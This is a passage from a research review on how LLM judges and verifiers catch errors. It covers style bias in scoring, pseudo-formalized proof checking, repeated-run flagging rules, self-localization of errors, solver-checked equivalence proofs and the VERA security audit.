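SBI fell slightly overall, but it rose for the two larger judges and fell only for the two smaller ones, although the larger ones also got better at recognizing substance. A judge can also get a low SBI by giving everything nearly the same score, as one specialist reviewing model apparently did. It had an SBI of 0.078 in one setting but never scored the better version higher. A judge that starts to distinguish between ideas uses a wider range of scores, so style can probably affect its scores more too.

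The note contained no scientific information, so the gains suggest that the judges' unaided scores understated their ability to recognize better content. But some of the gains may come from breaking ties, especially for Llama. The extractor's training examples were also rewritten ideas, so it may have learned to recognize how a model writes a hollow one.

Judges can overcorrect. When a strong general-purpose model wrote the notes instead, Qwen3.5-4B preferred the plain, better idea every time, but its substance recognition fell from 80% to 50%, apparently because it had started to mark down anything that sounded persuasive. A prompt to consider style before scoring also made Qwen3.5-4B worse, though the same prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's substance recognition from 46% to 73%.

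The extractor needed 2,000 training pairs and adds a model call for each idea. Ji and colleagues tested it only on research ideas, which have no answer key, so an idea counted as "better" if the researchers had asked for better content.

### Breaking a proof into parts

A program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but translating a proof into Lean is much more work than reading it. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, propose something in between:

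1. A model rewrites the proof as separate modules in ordinary language. Each states its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them. The model can then compare the rewrite with the original and repair any differences.
2. The model checks each module separately, assuming that the results it relies on are correct.
3. Another call to the model collects the complaints, sets aside trivial ones according to how strict the user wants to be, and gives a verdict.
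4. The process runs several times, and the proof passes only if every run passes it.

In one competition proof, an early result showed that a set of numbers can't contain both *d* and −*d*. A later step relied on all the nonzero numbers having the same sign, which doesn't follow from that result, since the set could contain 1 and −2. The model caught the mistake when the early result was stated as a premise next to the step that used it.

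On 200 competition proofs, an ordinary judge and the new method each found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, but the new method flagged 28% fewer correct steps. A harder test used 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected. The new method found more of these errors than the ordinary judge did, but each missed roughly 40%.

The third test used 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. In a single run with GPT-5.5, the new method found 66% of the errors and the ordinary judge found 54%, a difference of only about three errors. About three quarters of each method's flags were correct. Repeated runs add to the evidence, because rerunning the ordinary judge found almost nothing more, while rerunning the new method raised the share of errors it found to 71%.

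The same model read the same proofs both times, so it was evidently able to catch some errors that it missed in the original text. The new method also used more computation, which may account for part of the gain. On the competition proofs, the model still did better than the ordinary judge when it checked the entire rewritten proof in one call, so stating the premises explicitly seems to help even when the proof isn't split into shorter passages.

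Each run of the method needs a translation, a call for every module and a final verdict, although the researchers saved money on the third test by reusing one translation. As with the Prover9 method, the translation can also hide a gap by supplying a missing premise. Barkallah and colleagues expect the approach to work in other fields but tested it only on mathematics.

If any single run can reject a proof, more runs also mean more false rejections, because each run is another chance to flag a sound proof. Suppose one run catches an error 70% of the time and wrongly flags a sound proof 5% of the time. Three independent runs would then catch the error 97% of the time but reject 14% of sound proofs. If all three had to agree, they would catch the error only 34% of the time but almost never reject a sound proof.

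The second rule suits a team with too many false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes the AI judges at MagicSchool, whose classroom tools handle millions of messages a month. At first, only 0.6% of flags pointed to a real failure. The team then changed the judges to flag an output only if every repeated run failed it. They also softened the marking criteria and chose a suitable model for each judge. Together these changes cut false flags by 99%, and about half of the remaining flags pointed to real failures. The judges still caught every case in a synthetic test set, but the set contained only egregious failures, so the result doesn't show how many subtle errors the stricter rule misses.

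### Finding errors in a model's own steps

Dividing text into steps also helps models find their own mistakes. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026, *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*) had eight models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, solve problems one step at a time. When the answer was wrong, they asked the model to find its first wrong step. The model either saw its response as separate, labeled steps and gave the step's number, or saw the same response as continuous text and quoted the mistake.

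Depending on the model, the models named the first wrong step or an earlier one 36–90% of the time when the steps were labeled and 17–67% of the time when the text was continuous. Orderly structure, which is part of surface coherence, made errors easier to find here.

The comparison has weaknesses. Quoting a mistake may be harder than giving its step number. A model that always named the first step would score 100%, although the larger models usually named the exact step. Three Claude models, rather than people, produced the answer key.

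Models were 2.7 times as likely to reach a correct answer when they restarted from a point before the first error. But they first had to recognize that an answer was wrong. When they judged this for themselves, they corrected 10.8% of the wrong answers and made 3.9% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, a model that starts out right more than about 73% of the time would lose more right answers than it gained. If it started with 80 right answers out of 100, it would gain about two and lose about three.

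The models also became worse at recognizing correct answers as the process continued. Selection may explain part of that decline, because correct answers that a model recognizes leave the process, and many of those that remain are ones it had already failed to recognize.

### Checkers outside the judge

A separate program can check some claims that a model would otherwise judge for itself. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) asked five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to prove that pairs of short programs always give the same result. The models wrote their proofs as series of small claims. The researchers compared each model's judgments of its own claims with the results from cvc5, a program that tests logical claims mechanically.

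The models agreed with cvc5 on 98.8% of the claims, but accepted 27 of the 411 that it refuted (6.6%). The overall agreement overstates how well the models caught errors, because most of the claims were true. The published figures imply at least 2,200 claims, so a judge that accepted every claim would have agreed with cvc5 more than 80% of the time. Even so, 6.6% is a low rate of false acceptance. The models judged one short, precise claim at a time, so there was little surrounding text to hide an error.

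Errors were harder to see in ordinary prose. Opus correctly concluded that two programs for drawing a row of pixels were equivalent, but its proof wrongly stated that certain variables match at the start of every pass through the main loop. One program resets them at the end of a pass and the other at the start of the next, so in between, a variable can be 0 in one program and 5 in the other. Wang and colleagues had to reconstruct the proof by hand to show that the claim was false.

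Checking claims one at a time can miss faulty links between them. In 542 first attempts, the solver cvc5 confirmed every claim the model had left unproved, but in 32 of those attempts it refuted a link between claims.

Formal checking can also reject a proof when the conclusion is right. In free-form answers, the models correctly judged programs equivalent 90.6% of the time, but only 56.4% of their first proofs passed. More than a third of the rejected proofs failed because the checker couldn't parse them. With feedback from the checker, about 80% passed, but this took up to three full proofs per task plus separate attempts to fill gaps.

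All the program pairs were equivalent, so the study can't show how often the models would wrongly pass a pair that wasn't equivalent. The programs were also written in small invented languages. cvc5 followed loops only up to a limit, so even an accepted proof doesn't fully guarantee that two programs are equivalent.

A simpler checker can work when there is a source to check the text against. Kumar and colleagues tried a small model that only tests whether one statement follows from another. It found 92.7% of the errors, while an AI judge given the same source found 91.5%, and it raised a quarter fewer false alarms than the judge. But it did barely better than chance on summaries that paraphrased their source.

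Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) use a staged audit for security reviews in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*. In their example, a program frees an entry in memory and then tries to read the entry's name. A model correctly reported this kind of bug but gave the wrong location. Because of an outdated comment, it attributed the freeing to an earlier function that only removes the entry from an index. The same comment misled an AI judge that read the model's explanation. An engineer who trusted the model or the judge could have patched the wrong line.

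The VERA system has the reviewing model fill in a structured record instead of writing prose. The record lists each pointer, each operation that allocates, frees or uses memory, and the memory's state afterwards. Ordinary code checks most of these entries against the program, for instance by confirming that a named variable exists. An AI judge handles only the questions that need interpretation. In the example, the model has to record its assumption that the earlier function frees the entry, so the audit can compare that assumption with the code.

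VERA exposed 87% of the reasoning errors that judges of free-form explanations missed. That figure doesn't measure how many sound explanations VERA rejects. The audit tests the explanation rather than whether the bug exists, and each new type of bug must be defined in terms of states and operations. VERA works from an excerpt of the code, so it can flag a claim about a function outside the excerpt as unsupported but can't determine whether the claim is true.
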